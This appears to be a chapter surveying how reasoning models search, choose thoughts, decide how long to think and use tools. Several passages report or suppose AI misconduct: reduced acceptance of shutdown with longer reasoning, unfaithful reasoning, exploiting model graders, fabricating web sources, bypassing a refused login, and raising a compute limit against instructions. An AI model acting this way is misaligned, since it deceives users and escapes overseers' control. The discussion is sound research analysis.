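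If the objection is about what such models could ever do, it conflicts with Merrill and Sabharwal's proof. A transformer with the right weights can write out the steps of any search program, and it backtracks by writing that it is returning to an earlier point. The objection is much stronger as a claim about what trained models actually do. In the four-in-a-row study, some models wrote down deep lines of play and then chose moves as if they hadn't.

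A group at Apple made a related point in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). They gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made gradually harder, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well up to a certain puzzle size and then failed almost completely. Telling them how to solve the puzzle didn't help, which is surprising if their difficulty lies in finding a solution.

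Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The Apple group had asked models to write out every move, but a tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15. At the larger sizes, the full list is longer than a model can output. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models could write one. He also pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles have no solution.

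Output limits don't explain every failure, since some models went wrong at sizes where the full list of moves would have fit. But the Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of search anyway, because a simple rule gives each next move and a solver who knows it never has to compare alternatives. Failing to make 1,000 correct moves in a row shows that a model makes mistakes in long routine work, which is a real weakness but a different one from being bad at search.

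Results in mathematics are harder for the sceptics to explain. In 2026, He and colleagues tested open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters on competition problems. They let the models finish their chains of thought, then replaced the chains with filler and made the models answer immediately. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and by 69 on the 2025 AIME. On MATH-500, which has somewhat easier problems, the accuracy of four models of different sizes fell by between 52 and 60 points. The largest model solved the most problems without its chain, but its accuracy fell about as much as that of the smaller models.

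They also cut the chain short. The table compares how often Qwen3-32B then answered the 2024 AIME problems correctly with how often the shortened chain already contained the right answer.

| Share of the chain kept | Correct answers | Right answer already in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 75% | 60% | 68% |

When the chain was cut before the answer appeared, the model could hardly ever answer correctly. Cutting it should have made little difference if the model had worked out the answers at the start and written the rest for show. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain made almost no difference, presumably because the model only had to find the sentence with the result. Shuffling the individual tokens hurt accuracy as much as deleting the chain, even though the right answer was still there in at least a third of cases.

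So on these problems the system works out the answer in the text. The result may differ from four-in-a-row because the tasks differ. A four-in-a-row player can pick a reasonable move without looking ahead, whereas each calculation in a long proof or sum usually needs the result of the one before. The experiment doesn't show how much of the work was search, because deleting a chain that went directly to the answer, without considering any alternative, would reduce performance just as much.

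He and his colleagues point out that their theorems hold whether or not a person can understand the chain of thought or trust it. A model could need the chain as working memory and still describe its reasons wrongly, much as the tic-tac-toe model described the wrong board.

### Chains that outsiders can't read

Nearly all of these findings come from models whose developers let anyone read the full chain of thought. The other 13 models in the four-in-a-row tournament, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, return at most a summary that leaves out the intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues could count those models' wins but couldn't extract search trees from them. A summary is likely to drop the rejected candidates and abandoned lines, which a researcher would need to tell whether the model had searched. Outsiders also can't edit a hidden chain and rerun the model, so for the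 leading commercial models only the developers can check whether the look-ahead changes the answer.

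## From 2024: whether choosing the next thought is a goal-directed action

A reasoning model that writes "let me try another approach" changes what it will write next, and training has made such sentences common because they tended to come before right answers. That looks like goal-directed action. If it is, a system that only answers questions is acting even before anyone connects it to the outside world. Gwern used the word "action" this broadly in 2016, but the idea is much older. As Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) recount in *Selecting Computations*, the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1968 that a chess program could work out which lines of play were worth examining. In the 1980s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald began building a theory on this idea.

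### What a thought is worth

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) treated the steps of a game program's search as decisions "in the same sense as actions in the world". Their theory, which they developed further in 1991, is called rational metareasoning, or reasoning about what to reason about. It values a computation by how much it can be expected to improve the final choice. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give the formula as

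VOC(c, b) = E[max U(a′ | b′) − max U(a | b)] − cost(c).

Here b is what the system believes now, b′ is what it will believe after the computation c, and U is the expected value of an action given those beliefs. Each "max" is the value of the best available action, and E averages over the possible results of the computation.

Suppose a solver gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%. A right answer scores 1. The solver can run a check that points to the right answer 80% of the time, but running it subtracts 0.02 from the score. If the solver follows the check, it will be right 80% of the time instead of 60%, so running the check raises its expected score by 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. But suppose the solver starts out 90% sure of A. Even if the check points to B, A is still more likely, at 69%. The solver will answer A whatever the check shows, so running it lowers the expected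 score by 0.02.

Two checks can be worthwhile even when one isn't. If the 90% solver runs a second, independent check whenever the first points to B, and switches to B only if both checks point to it, it will be right 92.8% of the time. Checking subtracts about 0.025 on average, which leaves a net gain of 0.003. Hay and colleagues point out that this is why a rule that evaluates only one computation at a time tends to stop too early. Choosing thoughts well is therefore a planning problem of its own, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that solving it perfectly is intractable because finding the best sequence of computations itself takes a lot of computation. Rough solutions can still help. Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello evaluated one step at a time and soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions.

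The theory also distinguishes thoughts from outward actions. A gambler who tries a bad slot machine loses money, but Hay and colleagues note that a program usually uses no more computation to simulate a disastrous move than a good one. The program can therefore consider moves that would be reckless to make.

De Sabbata and colleagues apply the formula to language models by treating each token of the chain of thought as a computation and the possible answers as the actions. They score a chain by how much it raises the probability of the known correct answer, minus a penalty for its length. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to favour high-scoring chains. It got 50.1% on their tests with an average of 171 tokens, compared with 47.4% and 223 tokens for a method that rewarded only correct answers.

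### When rewards alone produce thinking

Russell and Wefald's program estimated what a search step was worth before taking it. Ordinary reinforcement learning calculates nothing of the kind, so it isn't obvious why it should produce thinking at all. Hanna and Corrado (2025) took up this puzzle in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*

Hanna and Corrado start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that learns from rewards. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which may earn a reward and lead to a new state. They add a second, internal state, along with "thought actions" that change only this internal state. Thought actions earn no reward, and the outside world doesn't change while the agent takes them. A chain of thought fits this description.

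| Part of the process | In a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Outward state | The question and as much of the answer as the model has written |
| Thought state | The chain of thought so far |
| Thought action | A token that the grader ignores |
| Outward action | A token of the answer |
| Reward | 1 if the answer is correct |
| End of the episode | The answer is complete |

Whether a token is a thought or an outward action thus depends on how the grader uses it. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its chain of thought in one language, the words in it began to affect the score, so by this definition they were no longer pure thoughts.

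Hanna and Corrado then prove that a perfect agent would never think. They discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, so an agent that thinks for k steps before acting gets only γᵏ times what it would have got by taking the same actions immediately. With γ = 0.9, thinking for three steps reduces the value to 73%.

Thinking helps an agent that isn't perfect yet. In the paper's example, an agent on a line of ten squares has to reach the right-hand end. Before learning, it always walks left in the first thought state and right in the second. After one round of learning, it switches to the second thought state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it no longer switches when it is close to the goal, and after ten it walks right from any square without switching.

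In general, learning selects a thought only if it improves the agent's prospects by enough to make up for the delay. Suppose the best immediate action is worth 0.5 and the delay multiplies later value by 0.9. A thought that leads to a position worth 0.6 is then worth taking, because 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, but one that leads to a position worth 0.55 is not, because 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. The agent must therefore already have abilities that thinking can bring into use. This is consistent with the Countdown experiments, in which reinforcement learning helped Qwen much more than Llama until Llama was trained on examples of checking and backtracking.

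The proof about perfect agents doesn't apply straightforwardly to language models, because it assumes that the agent could learn the right action for every situation. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't answer every question in one pass, however long it trains, so thinking remains useful to it after training. A reward like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, which covers only correctness and format, also doesn't penalize delay, and without such a penalty a perfect agent has no reason to prefer answering immediately.

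To see whether language models meet the condition, Hanna and Corrado had 11 open models add up five four-digit numbers. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 7.2%. When the prompt contained the running totals, accuracy rose to between 28.5% and 96.1%. This shows that the right text in the chain of thought makes a correct answer far more likely. But the researchers supplied correct totals, which left only one addition to do, and they didn't train the models to produce such steps themselves.

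### A word at the start of each step

Reinforcement learning makes a thought more common because it helped in the past. A system could also choose a thought because it predicts the thought will help now, which is closer to what people usually mean by acting for a goal. A model can repeat thoughts that helped before without predicting whether they will help now, just as a card player can start with 3 × 8 out of habit.

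*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats words such as "Wait", "So" and "Then" at the start of a reasoning step as actions that determine what kind of step comes next. In one experiment, a larger model wrote only the first token of each step, and a smaller model wrote everything else. The larger model's tokens made up 2.9% of the text but raised accuracy by 6.2% on average.

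Ling and colleagues also chose the opening words at random, which lowered average accuracy by 3.0 percentage points in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 4.3 points in one with 7 billion. The models' own choices were therefore better than random ones, but they could be improved. When a separate program paused the smaller model after each step, tried the possible opening words and favoured the most promising, accuracy rose by 4.0 points and the text became 22.3% shorter.

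Ling and colleagues conclude that current models choose their steps without foresight. Their results don't quite establish this, since a model could look ahead but judge badly. But the gain from adding a one-step look-ahead suggests that these small models weren't already looking ahead well, and that they choose the next thought mostly by a learned heuristic.

### Setting one's mind to a problem

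Philosophers disagree about whether even people act when they think. Boyle (2010), reviewing the essay collection *Mental Actions*, agreed with its editors that the topic had received too little attention. Wu's *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity* illustrates the disagreement with an example from Christopher Peacocke. Someone asks you who was prime minister of Czechoslovakia when the Soviet Union invaded. You try to remember, then judge that it was Dubček. (It was actually Oldřich Černík. Dubček led the Communist Party.) Peacocke counts both the remembering and the judging as actions. Alfred Mele says remembering is never an action, and Galen Strawson says neither remembering nor judging is.

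In a 2003 paper, Strawson compared thinking to throwing a dart. You can set your mind to a problem, repeat its key words to yourself or drag your attention back when it wanders, and these may be real actions. After that, he says, "The rest is waiting, seeing if anything happens" (quoted in Seli, 2017, *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*). The idea or decision then arrives without your control, as the dart enters the board without any further act of yours.

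On this view, "let me try another approach" is the part of a chain of thought that most resembles an action, because it sets up what comes next. The new approach then follows automatically. The experiment in which 2.9% of the tokens redirected the rest fits this view surprisingly well. But the model produces the announcement token by token, just as it produces everything after it, so if the new approach isn't an action because it is produced automatically, the announcement isn't one either.

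Wu makes the same objection about people. Repeating key words to yourself is a kind of imagining, which Strawson has already said is not an action. His argument also seems to rule out bodily actions such as reaching for a glass, since you don't choose the path of your arm, the force of your grip or the order in which your muscles contract. An argument that implies nobody ever acts must be wrong. Seli adds that Strawson seems to require direct control over a thought, but people lack that control even over the mental acts he accepts as actions.

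Strawson also relies on how thinking feels to him, but Seli doubts this evidence because a person's beliefs can change the feeling. In one experiment Seli describes, people who had read essays against free will showed a weaker implicit sense of controlling their actions. Nobody knows whether a language model's processing feels like anything, so this part of the argument can't support either conclusion about models.

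Peacocke counts more things as actions, including calculating, reasoning and judging. On his view, a model's second attempt and its final verdict could be actions, as well as the announcement. But Peacocke was writing about conscious thought, so his view applies to a model only if the model is conscious.

Wu's own account gives researchers more to test. Suppose a mathematics student in an exam needs to recall one axiom from the thousands of propositions in memory. If the recall is a mental action, the student's intention helps select the axiom by directing attention to what the task requires. Much of the process can still be automatic, just as a pianist can practise the left-hand part until it needs no thought and then play the whole piece intentionally.

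A reasoning model also has to select one continuation from many. To apply Wu's account, researchers could give a model the same failed attempt with different questions and see what it tries next. If its next approach suited each question, something in the model would be serving at least part of the function of an intention. If it wrote "let me try another approach" whenever the text looked like a stuck proof, and then repeated the same method, it would be writing the phrase only out of habit.

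Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes a different behavioural test in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. He argues that a system is committed to a goal if, when its internal limits change, it changes how it thinks to keep doing as well as those limits allow. For example, a model suddenly cut to a tenth of its usual tokens might switch from an exhaustive check to a good estimate. This test is about whether a system gets round its own limitations, rather than obstacles in the world as in Soares's test.

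Fleig-Goldstein thinks that this ability is necessary and sufficient for commitment, and that strong enough commitments to the relevant norms could make an AI responsible for what it does. The ability doesn't seem sufficient, though. A program like Russell and Wefald's would search less if each step took longer, but few people would call it committed to winning at Othello. He does allow that commitments can be weak, and measures their strength by which limits make the system fail. Even a strong commitment could be only to giving the right answer.

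### From directing thoughts to directing events

Even if choosing a thought counts as an action, it doesn't follow that the system has goals in the world. A thought in Hanna and Corrado's sense changes nothing outside the system, and its value comes from the answer it leads to. The episode ends when the answer is complete, so the system gets no extra reward for a thought that would also change what the reader does tomorrow.

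How far the aim extends depends on how much a training episode covers, though. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave models several problems to solve with a single token budget, and trained them to predict how much reasoning each problem would need and decide whether it was worth attempting. A model trained this way may give up on one question to save tokens for the others, so its choice of thoughts serves an aim that extends beyond the current question. The aim is still only to get answers right. But if an episode covered a month of business decisions and the reward was the month's profit, the same kind of training would favour thoughts for their effects on the world.

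The learning process doesn't separate thoughts from outward actions, as another of Hanna and Corrado's experiments shows. An agent on a 5×5 grid could either move or output one of three letters, which had no effect on the grid. It first learned by imitation to go to the lower right corner after an "A" and to the upper left corner after a "B". Its next task, to be learned by reinforcement learning, was to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left. It soon learned to output "A", walk to the first corner, output "B" and walk to the second. Agents without the earlier training never learned the task.

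A fourth agent, which had the earlier training but couldn't output letters, also began to learn the task, though much more slowly. This surprised Hanna and Corrado, who looked into it and found that moving down two or three times in a row affected the agent much as an "A" did, because the agent then tended to keep going towards the lower right corner. It was using moves in the world to do what the letters had done for the other agent. The Sokoban network that walked in circles to gain thinking time did something similar.

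So a system that has learned to take useful steps may take them wherever it can, whether in its reasoning or in its environment. But this agent was tiny and had practised moving around the same grid from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that training on questions teaches a system to act. Arghal and colleagues' study, in which a reasoning model fetched a key to open a door, doesn't show this either, because the ability may have come from the model's other training. A direct test would train one copy of a model only on mathematics questions, then compare it with an untrained copy in an environment where steps have lasting effects.

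Such training could instill a habit of persistence rather than an aim. When an approach fails in a chain of thought, trying another takes only a few more tokens, so training can reward persistence without teaching caution. The habit is harmless in algebra, but it could do real damage when a website refuses a login and the system next tries to bypass it, even if the system aims only to answer the question.

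## From late 2024: how long a model thinks before it answers

A reasoning model has to stop trying new approaches at some point and answer, and the point where it stops is a clue to what it is aiming for. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A satisficer selling a house accepts the first offer above some price, while a maximizer waits for a better offer until waiting costs more than it is likely to bring. The difference matters for safety because a system that settles for a good enough answer will soon have no use for more computing power, but one that always prefers a slightly better answer could use any amount.

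### Stopping rules

Suppose that after n thousand tokens of thinking, a model's chance of answering correctly is

1 − 0.6e^(−n/2).

The chance of a right answer is 40% with no thinking and climbs towards 100%, with each token helping less than the one before. A satisficer with a threshold of 90% stops at about 3,600 tokens. Suppose a maximizer scores 1 for a right answer and loses 0.01 per thousand tokens. It stops when further thinking raises the chance by less than one percentage point per thousand tokens, which happens at about 6,800 tokens and 98% accuracy. Without that penalty, the maximizer runs until it reaches its limit, because every token still raises the chance.

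The length of one answer can't distinguish these rules, because a maximizer with a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens also stops at 3,600. The table therefore also includes a question on which thinking helps one-fifth as quickly (n/10 instead of n/2) and a system that stops at 4,000 tokens out of habit.

| Stopping rule | First question | Slower question |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer, 90% threshold | 3,600 tokens, 90% | 17,900 tokens, 90% |
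| Maximizer paying 0.01 | 6,800 tokens, 98% | 17,900 tokens, 90% |
| Maximizer paying 0.05 | 3,600 tokens, 90% | 1,800 tokens, 50% |
| Maximizer paying nothing | Runs to its limit | Runs to its limit |
| Habit | 4,000 tokens, 92% | 4,000 tokens, 60% |

The satisficer reaches the same confidence in both answers, while a maximizer penalized for each token stops at a lower accuracy when progress is slow. Real models don't follow such tidy curves, but the table shows the difference to look for.

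### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward did not penalize length, so any check that made a right answer slightly more likely raised the expected reward, however many tokens it took. Early reasoning models checked their answers a great deal. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, describe how QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from Alibaba, added 2 and 3. It reached 5 after 39 tokens but wrote 901 in total, which included 13 solutions. It counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction and converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals.

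On three sets of mathematics problems, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 usually gave two to four solutions per problem. Among responses that contained the right answer, the first solution was right more than 92% of the time. The later solutions may still have been useful, because the wrong first solutions can't be identified in advance. If using more tokens has no downside, it makes sense to check every first solution to correct the few that are wrong.

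The models checked their work more on easy problems than on difficult ones, which is harder to explain. In a set of competition problems, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels and 3.0 on the two hardest, while R1 averaged 4.6 and 3.9. Both still wrote more tokens on the hard problems, where each solution took longer. A satisficer would stop soonest on the problems it was surest about, and a maximizer with no reason to save tokens would not stop early on either kind. The pattern looks more like a routine of solving, checking and checking another way. Chen and colleagues also trained QwQ to prefer shortened versions of its own correct answers, which cut its output on one test by 48.6% without hurting accuracy.

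*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that models also abandoned promising approaches too soon on hard mathematics problems, and that they switched approaches more often in wrong answers.

### Forcing a model to stop or continue

The simplest way to control how long a model thinks is with a separate program. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked examples, then used this method. To cut thinking short, the program inserted the marker that ends the chain of thought, which forced the model to answer. To extend it, the program blocked that marker and wrote "Wait" instead. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to finish, but after "Wait" it counted again and found three.

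Adding "Wait" repeatedly raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The improvement had levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the same model did better after a fourth "Wait" and worse after a fifth. Most or all of the apparent benefit of longer thinking came from the model doing badly when the program cut it short. The model apparently did close to its best when it stopped by itself.

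Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the price into training instead. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each question and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the reward

(1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |tokens requested − tokens used|.

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction lowers the reward by 0.3. A model that needs only 1,000 tokens when the instruction specifies 3,000 therefore gains 0.6 by padding its reasoning to the target length.

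A variant treats the number as an upper limit and rewards only right answers. A right answer that exactly reaches the limit gets 0.5, and shorter ones get more, up to 1. With the same factor of 0.0003, the reward reaches 1 at about 1,670 tokens under the limit, and saving more tokens doesn't increase it.

After training, the model's average length on mathematics was within about 3% of the request, but off by 20% to 40% on other subjects. Its accuracy rose with the length requested. Changing a number in the prompt could therefore make the same model reason quickly or thoroughly. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using both of these rewards to train a model from the Korean company Naver, with limits of up to 16,384 tokens.

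### A training limit that became a habit

Developers can also penalize length unintentionally. Long outputs make training expensive, so developers usually cut them off at a fixed length, and an output that hasn't reached an answer by then gets no reward. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained three small open models this way. The table shows the accuracy of one, Qwen3.5-4B, on AIME problems before and after mathematics training with a cap of about 8,000 tokens.

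| Tokens allowed in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

The trained model was much better within the cap but hardly used any extra tokens when allowed more. With 64,000 tokens available, it wrote about 6,200 on average, compared with 27,300 before training. Training with a 4,000-token cap had a similar effect, raising the score by 34.8 percentage points at 4,000 tokens and lowering it by 30.2 at 64,000.

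A satisficer with a high threshold would have kept thinking about the many problems it was getting wrong, unless it was badly overconfident. A maximizer with no penalty for using tokens would also have kept thinking. A maximizer that had learned about the cap might have stopped early if it assumed the cap still applied, but models not trained to follow a token budget largely ignored one stated in the prompt. Answers were also shorter in subjects outside the training. On programming problems, the average length fell from 38,300 tokens to 8,300, while accuracy fell by only one point.

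When Zavidnyi and colleagues used "Wait" to make the model trained with the 4,000-token cap keep reasoning, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens but solved no more AIME problems. They conclude that it had learned a compressed way of reasoning, not just a habit of stopping early. Ordinary training on chains of thought that had been artificially cut short produced the same effect, so reinforcement learning wasn't essential. Training on naturally short chains did not produce it.

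### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

A maximizer that correctly judged the value of each computation would never think past the point where thinking helps, even if tokens were free. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents questions on which some models think past that point. One kind mentions an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time without reasoning but only 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning, or about 80% when the distractions were snippets of code. As OpenAI's o3 reasoned longer, its accuracy stayed level with the probability statements and improved with the code.

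In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it the real grades of 8 or 16 other students largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of models' reasoning by asking for more or less of it. They also sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones, which is weaker evidence because a model that is struggling tends to write more. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but it didn't fall like this when the researchers asked for more thinking. Longer reasoning did no harm on ordinary arithmetic tests. The other questions were built to mislead models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results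 show only that those models didn't reliably stop at the best point.

### Predicting the length before the first word

Part of what determines how long a model thinks is already present before it starts. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, June 2025) trained linear probes to predict the length of the chain of thought from activations at the token that opens it. The predicted and actual lengths had a correlation of 0.84 on mathematics problems of five difficulty levels.

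They then subtracted the average activations for the easiest problems from the averages for each harder level. All four differences pointed in almost the same direction, and they were larger for harder problems. Adding more of this direction to the activations made the model think for longer, and subtracting it made the model think less and usually lowered accuracy. The final answer after the chain of thought stayed the same length. Adding a modest amount raised the AIME score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 50.4% to 55.0%, but larger amounts stopped helping.

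The direction works largely by changing the probability of the marker that ends the thinking. This doesn't require the model to represent or choose a length in advance. If the chance of stopping at each token falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000, the average length doubles. The probe may also be detecting little more than how hard the problem looks. That would explain why the Tele-Lens study, which tested each of its tasks separately, mostly found length hard to predict. Sheng and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen models, so the result may not hold for other families.

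### Effort settings in late 2026

Commercial developers now let users choose a model's level of reasoning effort. According to documentation from the software company Docker, the settings run from "none" to "max" for OpenAI's newest models and from "minimal" to "high" for Google's Gemini 3. Users of the older Gemini 2.5 set a number of tokens instead.

Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, describes five levels for Claude, from "low" to "max", and calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the model decides for each request whether to think and for how long. The only hard limit is a separate cap on total output. The level is part of the model's prompt, much like the instruction in L1.

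In the stopping example, lower effort resembles a higher penalty per token. Anthropic writes that at "max" effort, its Fable 5.2 model works "without regard to token cost", often for only a small gain over the level below. Models at this setting can still skip thinking when they only have to process a tool's result, and they tend to think less per request as a conversation gets longer, so they don't behave like a maximizer that faces no penalty for using tokens.

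Effort also affects how thorough a model is. At lower levels, Claude makes fewer calls to outside tools. In long tasks at "low", Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, leave out a check or stop early. These claims come from advice to customers rather than an experiment, but they agree with the four-in-a-row study, where GPT-OSS-120B searched more widely and won more often at high effort than at medium. The user therefore partly controls how close a model comes to maximizing on each question.

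Longer thinking might also bring out aims that don't appear in quick answers. Gema and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and hardly changed for DeepSeek-R1. These differences count against the idea that thinking longer pushes every model towards self-preservation. Sonnet 4 also often questioned whether its stated preference was real or simulated, and answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of what a model would do.

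### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

Even a system that truly satisficed might not be safe. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considered a system that accepts any plan whose expected result reaches a target. One such plan is to become a maximizer of the same quantity, since a maximizer can be expected to get at least as much of it. This may also be the easiest plan for a system that can rewrite itself.

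A commenter illustrated this with a game show. Sally is satisfied with an expected prize of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can refuse to get 10 instead. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she first makes herself a maximizer, she will refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected prize to 9 and meets her target.

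The same thing can happen in a chain of thought. Suppose an answer requires two steps, each on the curve of the first question above, and the system's target is 90% confidence in the whole answer. If it stops each step at 90%, both steps will be right only 81% of the time. Stopping each step at 98% would give 96%. But the system could also raise its threshold from 90% to 95% per step, which takes about 5,000 tokens instead of 3,600 and just reaches the target. Sally could likewise decide beforehand to refuse the 9. The argument is still worrying because it shows that a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer, but it doesn't show that a satisficer has to become one.

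Another commenter objected that the satisfaction should be part of the system's utility function, the measure of how much it values each outcome. If 10 paperclips are worth no more to it than 9, it gains nothing by maximizing paperclips. Armstrong replied that such a system is already a maximizer, but of a quantity with a ceiling. He also warned in his post that a system with a ceiling might obsessively count its paperclips to make sure they are all there. QwQ's 13 solutions to 2 + 3 look a little like this repeated counting.

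A stronger reason to doubt that the argument applies to language models is that they stop thinking out of a learned habit, which is not a utility function. Armstrong's satisficer compares plans by their expected results, including plans to change itself. A language model stops thinking when it produces a certain marker, without comparing whether to change itself or stay as it is. Qwen3.5-4B left about nine-tenths of its token allowance unused while getting over 40% of the problems wrong, which is hard to explain if it was weighing tokens against right answers.

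This reply covers only how models currently stop thinking. A model could apply Armstrong's reasoning in its chain of thought if it planned its own thinking there. Zhao, Tian and colleagues have already trained models to divide a token budget among several problems.

### Using more tokens and acquiring more computers

A model that thinks for 60,000 tokens instead of 6,000 uses more computation, but the software stops it at a limit someone else set. Thinking longer doesn't give it more computing power for the next question. Bostrom worried about a system that would raise the limit by acquiring more computers. The experiments on thinking length gave models no way to do that, so they can't show whether a model would.

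The stopping rule affects how much a system could gain from more computers. On the first question above, the satisficer gains nothing from thinking beyond 3,600 tokens. A maximizer with free tokens always gains something from more, but after 20,000 tokens its chance of being wrong is already about 3 in 100,000, so it would go to the trouble of getting more only if it cared about extremely small improvements. The incentive to get more computers is greater on a question that needs far more thinking than the limit allows, because even a satisficer would fall short of its threshold there.

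Researchers could test this by giving a model a question that takes 20,000 tokens to answer, setting a limit of 10,000, and storing the limit in a file the model can edit. Raising the limit with permission would just be a sensible use of what the model has been given. If the model also raised it after being told not to, it would be seeking resources in the sense that worried Bostrom, even if its only goal was to answer the question.

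## From 2025: tools and web research inside a single answer

A model that reasons only in text can't get information that isn't already in its parameters or prompt, however many tokens it uses. Since 2025, commercial reasoning models have been able to search the web and run programs during a chain of thought, so answering one question can involve hundreds of small actions outside the model. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had already trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a simple text-only web browser in *WebGPT*.

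### A browser with a few commands

At each step, WebGPT received a summary containing the question and the part of the web page it was looking at, and had to reply with one command. It could search Bing, follow a link, scroll, go back, find a phrase on the page, save a quotation or stop browsing. After at most 100 actions, it wrote its answer from the quotations it had saved. The model had nowhere to write down a plan, because any text that wasn't a command counted as a wasted action and each step began from a fresh prompt, with the summary as the only memory of earlier steps.

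WebGPT first learned by imitating about 6,000 examples of people using the browser. Nakano and colleagues then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a second network to score answers as people would. The best version researched each question 64 times, and a program around the model selected the answer that the second network scored highest. This is a form of search, but the selection happened outside the model. People preferred the selected answers to the human demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time.

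Nakano and colleagues saw two ways such training could go wrong. First, people judged the answers partly by their references, so training could reward the model for picking references that looked convincing instead of ones that fairly reflected the evidence. Second, a model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. Even if no demonstrator had done this, reinforcement learning would probably reward it if the model ever did it by chance, and the model could learn it that way.

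Nakano and colleagues judged the second risk very low for WebGPT, which could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. But the example shows how a system could change the world to raise an answer's score, even if what happened to Wikipedia afterwards had no bearing on its choices. They thought developers should need stronger evidence of safety before connecting more capable models to the web, even during training.

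### Thinking between searches

In February 2025 OpenAI launched deep research, a version of its o3 reasoning model that spends 5 to 30 minutes on a question and can draw on hundreds of web pages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it learned to carry out a plan in many steps, backtrack and react to what it found through reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks. On a set of expert-level tasks, it succeeded more often when OpenAI allowed it more tool calls.

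According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), training rewarded the model for its answers. Another reasoning model graded each response against a known answer or, for more open questions, a list of criteria. DeepSeek had avoided using models as graders because the model being trained can exploit them.

Two months later OpenAI released o3 itself and a smaller model, o4-mini, which could use the same kinds of tools in ordinary conversations. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) explains that reinforcement learning had taught the models when to use a tool as well as how. The process is a loop:

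1. The model thinks about what it needs to know.
2. It writes a tool call, such as a search query or a short program.
3. Software outside the model carries out the call and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the result, revises its plan if necessary, and either goes back to the first step or answers.

If h is the text so far, c the new thought, a the tool call and o the result, each round turns h into

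h′ = (h, c, a, o).

In a plain chain of thought there is no o, so the model itself writes everything after the question.

OpenAI's example is the question of how summer energy use in California will compare with last year's. The model can search for data from public utilities, write a forecasting program, draw a graph and explain the result. Suppose its first search finds last summer's figures but nothing for the coming August. The model might look up a temperature forecast and write a program that estimates demand from temperature. If the program gets last year's demand wrong by a tenth, the model might search for figures on rooftop solar panels. The user didn't ask about solar panels, and the model couldn't have known at the start that it would need those figures.

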